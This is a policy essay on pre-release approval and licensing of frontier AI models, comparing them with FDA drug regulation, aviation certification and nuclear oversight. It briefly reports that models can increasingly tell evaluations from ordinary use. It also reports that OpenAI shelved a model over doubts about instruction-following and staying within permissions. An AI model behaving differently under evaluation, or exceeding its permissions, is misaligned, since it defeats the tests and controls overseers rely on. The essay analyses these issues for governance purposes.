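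Some American proposals would instead protect developers who meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield a developer from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its AI and a client suffers harm. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

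Such a shield could persuade developers to accept supervision before Congress is willing to require it. But van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that it would also give developers less reason to do more than the certifier asks, which could freeze safety practices while researchers are still learning what works. A certifier that depended on developers for its income would also have a reason to be lenient, as the companies that test cars in Europe do. If the certifier missed a danger, victims of misuse would lose their claim against the developer, and the criminal who harmed them would probably be unable to pay.

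## Could approval before release work for frontier AI?

An agency that approved models before release could act without waiting for someone to get hurt and sue, and it could stop a company from risking a catastrophe it could never pay for. But it would have to be able to identify a model, test it and keep it off the market. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether frontier AI met the conditions that had made approval possible for medicines: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure the risk, testing and development that the regulator can observe, and control over unapproved activity. They doubted that it did in 2024, but thought it might in time, since drug regulation had taken most of a century to develop.

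### A product that keeps changing

The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. A finished AI model is also easy to identify in one respect, because its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that amount to a single computer file. An agency could keep a copy and compare it with the one the company runs.

But what people can do with the model depends on more than the file. A company or customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or build software around it that lets it search the web or attempt a task many times. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 20 attempts, and someone adds a program that runs it 50 times and recognises a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 92%, even though the weights have not changed. Carpenter and Ezell warn that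 such changes make it hard to tell when a modified model counts as a new product that needs its own approval.

Models are also replaced quickly. In 2024 *Certified Safe* put the gap between generations at one to two years. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and by early October its head of safety systems had already described the weaknesses of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A good safety record for one model gives an agency evidence about the next only if the two are alike. With both the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, resemblance to an older product hid a new danger.

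### Few firms at the frontier, more behind it

Identifying the firms is easier, for now. The most capable models of 2024 cost more than $100m to train, and *Certified Safe* projected the first $1bn training run by 2027 if the trend continued. Only a few companies can spend that much.

Many more firms can match what the leaders achieved a year or two earlier. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. These are the costs of running a model, so they do not show directly how many firms could build one. But smaller models have also caught up with older large ones. *Certified Safe* notes that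 in late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

More efficient training methods are a problem for any rule that uses computing power to decide which models need approval. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and these methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations this year will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, so a company can then build an equally dangerous one without applying for approval. If the agency lowers the threshold to keep up, it will soon have to review models from small companies and universities.

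An approval process might not need to keep up fully with frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's danger depends on what people could already do without it and on how well society can defend itself. An ability to find security flaws is less alarming once defenders have used the same ability to fix them. This reasoning is weaker for biological weapons, because distributing a vaccine takes longer than distributing a software update.

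Often one company builds a model and another offers it to the public. Carpenter and Ezell note that the second company may choose the safeguards and monitor the users, but may lack the expertise and inside information to test the model properly. An agency might therefore need to license both companies.

### Tests that resemble a drug trial

Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. Nothing similar exists for AI catastrophes, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to approval before release.

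Testing what people can do with a model's help gives better evidence of the danger than giving the model a written biology exam. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

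But a trial that finds no significant difference does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose a trial divides 153 people into two roughly equal groups, and AI help doubles the share who succeed from 10% to 20%. The usual statistical test would miss this effect more often than not. The trial would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having too few participants usually hurts a drug company, which has to prove that its drug works, but it helps a company whose product is being tested for danger, because the danger is less likely to show up. An agency would therefore have to say in advance how large an effect the trial must be able to rule out.

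The evidence also goes out of date quickly. When Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, the models in it were more than half a year old. An agency that required a trial like this for every model would often decide after the company had a successor ready.

The FDA has a partial solution to a similar problem. Carpenter and Ezell describe how it approves many drugs on stand-in measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. A quick test of how well a model solves laboratory problems could be a similar stand-in, if occasional trials with people confirmed that it predicted what novices could do with the model's help. Researchers would have to keep checking that it did, since this might change as models improved.

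Some dangers are hard to test for because nobody has thought of them. Developers already use red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators use to see whether a bank could survive a crisis. Stress tests before 2008 did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Models can also increasingly distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

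Even imperfect tests can reveal serious problems. In October 2026, IT之家 reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A regulator with the same results could have refused approval. Deciding whether to approve a model that passes every test is harder, because nobody can say how much reassurance that should give.

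### What an agency could see and stop

Drug companies cannot easily test a product in secret. They must register an experimental drug with the FDA before giving it to patients, and doctors, hospitals and outside statisticians take part in the trials. An AI company can run thousands of tests on its own computers without telling anyone. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

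Reviewing frontier AI models before release would take a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even rules for medicines need people to enforce them. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later. However, AI would need far fewer examiners than banking does if the rules covered only the leading companies.

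Large-scale training would be hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. *Certified Safe* therefore treats secret training as a fairly minor problem and secret use as a much more serious one. A company might win approval for one model and then offer customers another, or use an unapproved model internally. Unlike a drug company, which earns little from a medicine it cannot sell, an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

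An unreleased model can also cause harm if someone steals it. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with failed drugs, which mostly do no harm if they stay unsold. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Approval before sale would not have prevented that leak, since Meta had not put the model on sale. Some proposals would therefore also require permission before training.

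A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. An approval agency could therefore stop a dangerous open-weight model only before its release. If a foreign developer published the weights, the agency could not stop the model even then, because Americans could download it without buying anything from a company the agency could punish.

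Strict rules in one country might also encourage developers to move to another. Carpenter and Ezell offer some hope from the history of medicines, where European regulators moved towards the stricter American standard instead of competing to be lenient. But a drug sold only in Germany did not endanger patients in Ohio, whereas a virus designed with a German AI model could. Approval of AI would therefore depend much more on other countries requiring it too. No international AI regulator exists yet, but in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined some 400 scientists in calling for one (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

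### Two designs for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out an early proposal in 2023. They wanted governments to first develop safety standards and require companies to report what they were building. Licences would come later, and only for models that might cause large-scale harm where weaker rules seemed inadequate. A company would need a licence to release such a model widely, and perhaps to develop it. They noted that America already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who handle certain dangerous germs.

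A company's test results would determine what it could do with its model. If the model posed no severe risk, the company could release it without special restrictions. If the results were unclear, it might have to monitor the model for a year or so and keep the weights away from risky recipients. A model with both dangerous and safe uses would need safeguards, such as checks on who was using it. If the company could not control a model's severe risks, it could not release the model and should consider deleting it.

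The aircraft-style scheme in *Certified Safe* is much more detailed. Before starting work, a company would tell a new federal agency how much computing power it planned to use. If the total exceeded 10²⁶ calculations, the company would need permission to train the model. Its application would describe the design, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centre. The company would also have to predict how capable the model would be at various points during training.

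Those predictions would give the agency an early warning. Suppose a company expects its model to match existing ones only at the end of training, but the model does so a third of the way through. The agency could order a pause until the company had improved its security and explained what it now expected. Companies would have good reason to predict accurately, because too low a forecast could interrupt training and too high a forecast would mean paying for unnecessary precautions.

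While training continued, the agency would write the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment for each one to show that the model met it. The company would then run the experiments on the finished model. Officials would have full access to the weights, repeat a secret sample of the experiments and add some of their own. If the model passed, the agency would specify where and how the company could use it. Afterwards, the company would have to keep testing the model, report harmful incidents and admit inspectors. The agency could suspend or revoke its approval.

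The plan deals with theft and internal use better than a simple check before sale would. Its weak point is the list of requirements. One aviation rule requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after a landing. Nobody can yet write an equally precise rule to ensure that a model will not deceive its users or help a terrorist. *Certified Safe* accepts that a precise list might leave out an important danger while appearing to guarantee safety, and suggests starting with broader principles. But broad principles give officials more discretion, which many opponents of licensing fear.

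### The case for approval

The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has the most power just before a product goes on sale, because the company cannot earn money from it without permission. The FDA's record of removing drugs already on sale is much weaker. Fines are a poor substitute, since a rich technology company can treat them as a cost of doing business.

Approval can also produce knowledge that the market would not. The institute says that people knew little about how medicines worked until companies had to study them to get approval. AI developers likewise have little reason to publish what they learn about their models' faults. The institute adds that an agency should assess both whether an AI product is safe and whether it works, because nobody can weigh the risks against benefits that the company has only claimed.

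Another advantage, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that a drug company has a reason to keep the regulator's trust even when its existing drugs are selling well, because it earns most from its newest products. This incentive should be even stronger for AI companies, which depend on releasing a new model every few months. If a company concealed a bad test result and the agency found out, the company's next application might take much longer.

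*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's for drugs. Hinton said on a podcast that a company should have to persuade a regulator that its AI is safe before releasing it. The idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Hinton also estimated, in what he called a guess, that only a year or two might remain before the situation became far worse.

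If he is right about the timing, the usual advice to start with light rules and learn from experience is risky. The United States learned from the elixir and thalidomide disasters because it survived both and could change the law afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell, who favour gradual learning, admit that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from. But Anderljung and colleagues warn that rules written too early could lock poor methods into law and burden safety research.

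### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made the best-known case against licensing in 2023, in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They objected that official reviews could not keep up with frequent updates, a problem AI shares with other software. Delay also matters more for AI than for medicines. If a model earns most of its money in the six months before a successor replaces it, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time, compared with less than 2% for a drug with ten years of protected sales.

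Supporters of approval before release can shorten the delay it causes but not remove it. Under the plan in *Certified Safe*, officials would do much of their work during the months of training, and a company could fix a security problem in a released model without taking the model offline. The company would notify the agency, which might have some tests repeated. The agency would still need time with the finished model, and a company might hold back a useful improvement to avoid another review.

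Thierer and Chilson also shared Stigler's concern that established companies would use the rules against rivals. Guha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, recognise that compliance could be a heavy burden for small firms, as *Certified Safe* notes. A $20m review would add 2% to the cost of a $1bn model but 20% to the cost of a $100m one. Hinton told the podcast that getting a drug through the FDA costs roughly $1bn, according to IT之家. A requirement that expensive would shut out almost everyone except the largest technology companies.

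The usual reply is that most small firms would not have to apply, because their models would fall below the threshold, and that the government could subsidise any that did. This is convincing as long as dangerous models remain very expensive to build. If a small company can build one cheaply, either its model escapes review or the agency has to impose the burden of approval on it. The AI Now Institute sees many advantages in the FDA's approach but accepts that FDA requirements have reduced competition among drug companies.

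Another objection is that the criteria would be arbitrary. Thierer and Chilson say that auditing an algorithm is not like auditing a company's accounts, where the numbers either add up or do not. People disagree about how much privacy to give up for security, or accuracy for safety, and no experiment can settle the matter. This is a good reason not to let an agency decide questions such as whether a chatbot is fair. It is less persuasive for a narrow question like whether a model helps novices make a virus, since almost everyone agrees that it should not and the dispute is over how to measure whether it does.

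The Cato Institute worries that officials would use vague criteria to punish companies they disliked, and it wants Congress to replace the informal system of 2026 with a law limited to significant risks. It notes that under a system set up by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons for their decisions and let companies challenge them. That would answer much of the complaint about arbitrary power, but not the complaint about delay. An agency could give public reasons and still keep its tests secret by publishing the dangers it tests for and withholding the questions, as school examiners do.

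Both groups also see a danger to free speech, because an official who can block a model may influence what it tells people. The pressure on ABC over its broadcasting licences shows that this fear is reasonable. One answer is to let the agency judge only what a model can do, such as break into a computer, and not the opinions it expresses. Courts have allowed restrictions on code because of what it does when it runs. Even so, a government that wanted to punish a company for its chatbot's politics could find a technical reason to delay the company's next model. Short deadlines and quick access to a court would make that harder.

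Finally, Thierer and Chilson argue that AI is too general for one agency. The risks of AI in a lorry differ from those of AI in a music program, and existing agencies already understand lorries. The AI Now Institute partly agrees. It does not endorse a new agency, and it thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than the models underneath them, because nobody can list every harm that a general model might cause. This argument is convincing for a medical chatbot or a self-driving car, but no transport or medical regulator would check whether a general chatbot helps with biological weapons. Someone has to test the underlying model for that, even if the test cannot cover every other harm.

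### Frontier AI beside the historical cases

The table below adds frontier AI to the earlier comparison of ten technologies. It uses the same nine features, each worded to describe the condition that tended to create demand for approval or make it feasible. None of the approved technologies had all nine.

| Feature | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 | Does it share the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| A single event can do enormous harm | Some experts fear a catastrophe, but none has happened | In part |
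| Victims cannot trace the harm | Families can often read what a chatbot wrote, but victims of AI-assisted crime may never learn which model the criminal used | In part |
| Firms cannot pay for the worst accident | The largest can pay for most injuries to individuals, but not for a catastrophe | Yes |
| A valid test exists before sale | For some dangerous abilities, though results soon go out of date | In part |
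| The product is a stable unit | The weights of one version are fixed, but companies keep adding tools and replacing versions | Mostly not |
| There are few firms | Only a handful build the most capable models, but more can match older ones each year | Yes, for now |
| Firms can recall the product | Yes, if it runs on their own computers, but not if they have published the weights | In part |
| A disaster prompted a law | No. Officials acted in 2026 because of what models might do | No |
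| The industry wants or accepts approval | Anthropic wants a legal power to block unsafe releases, while OpenAI asked for licences in 2023 but objected to the 2026 process becoming permanent | In part |

The reasons for requiring approval of frontier AI seem most similar to those for nuclear power, but an approval system seems about as hard to run as one for software. An agency could watch a handful of AI companies as closely as inspectors watch reactors, even with imperfect tests. It could not do that if hundreds of companies were able to build equally dangerous models, and the falling cost of AI is making that more likely.
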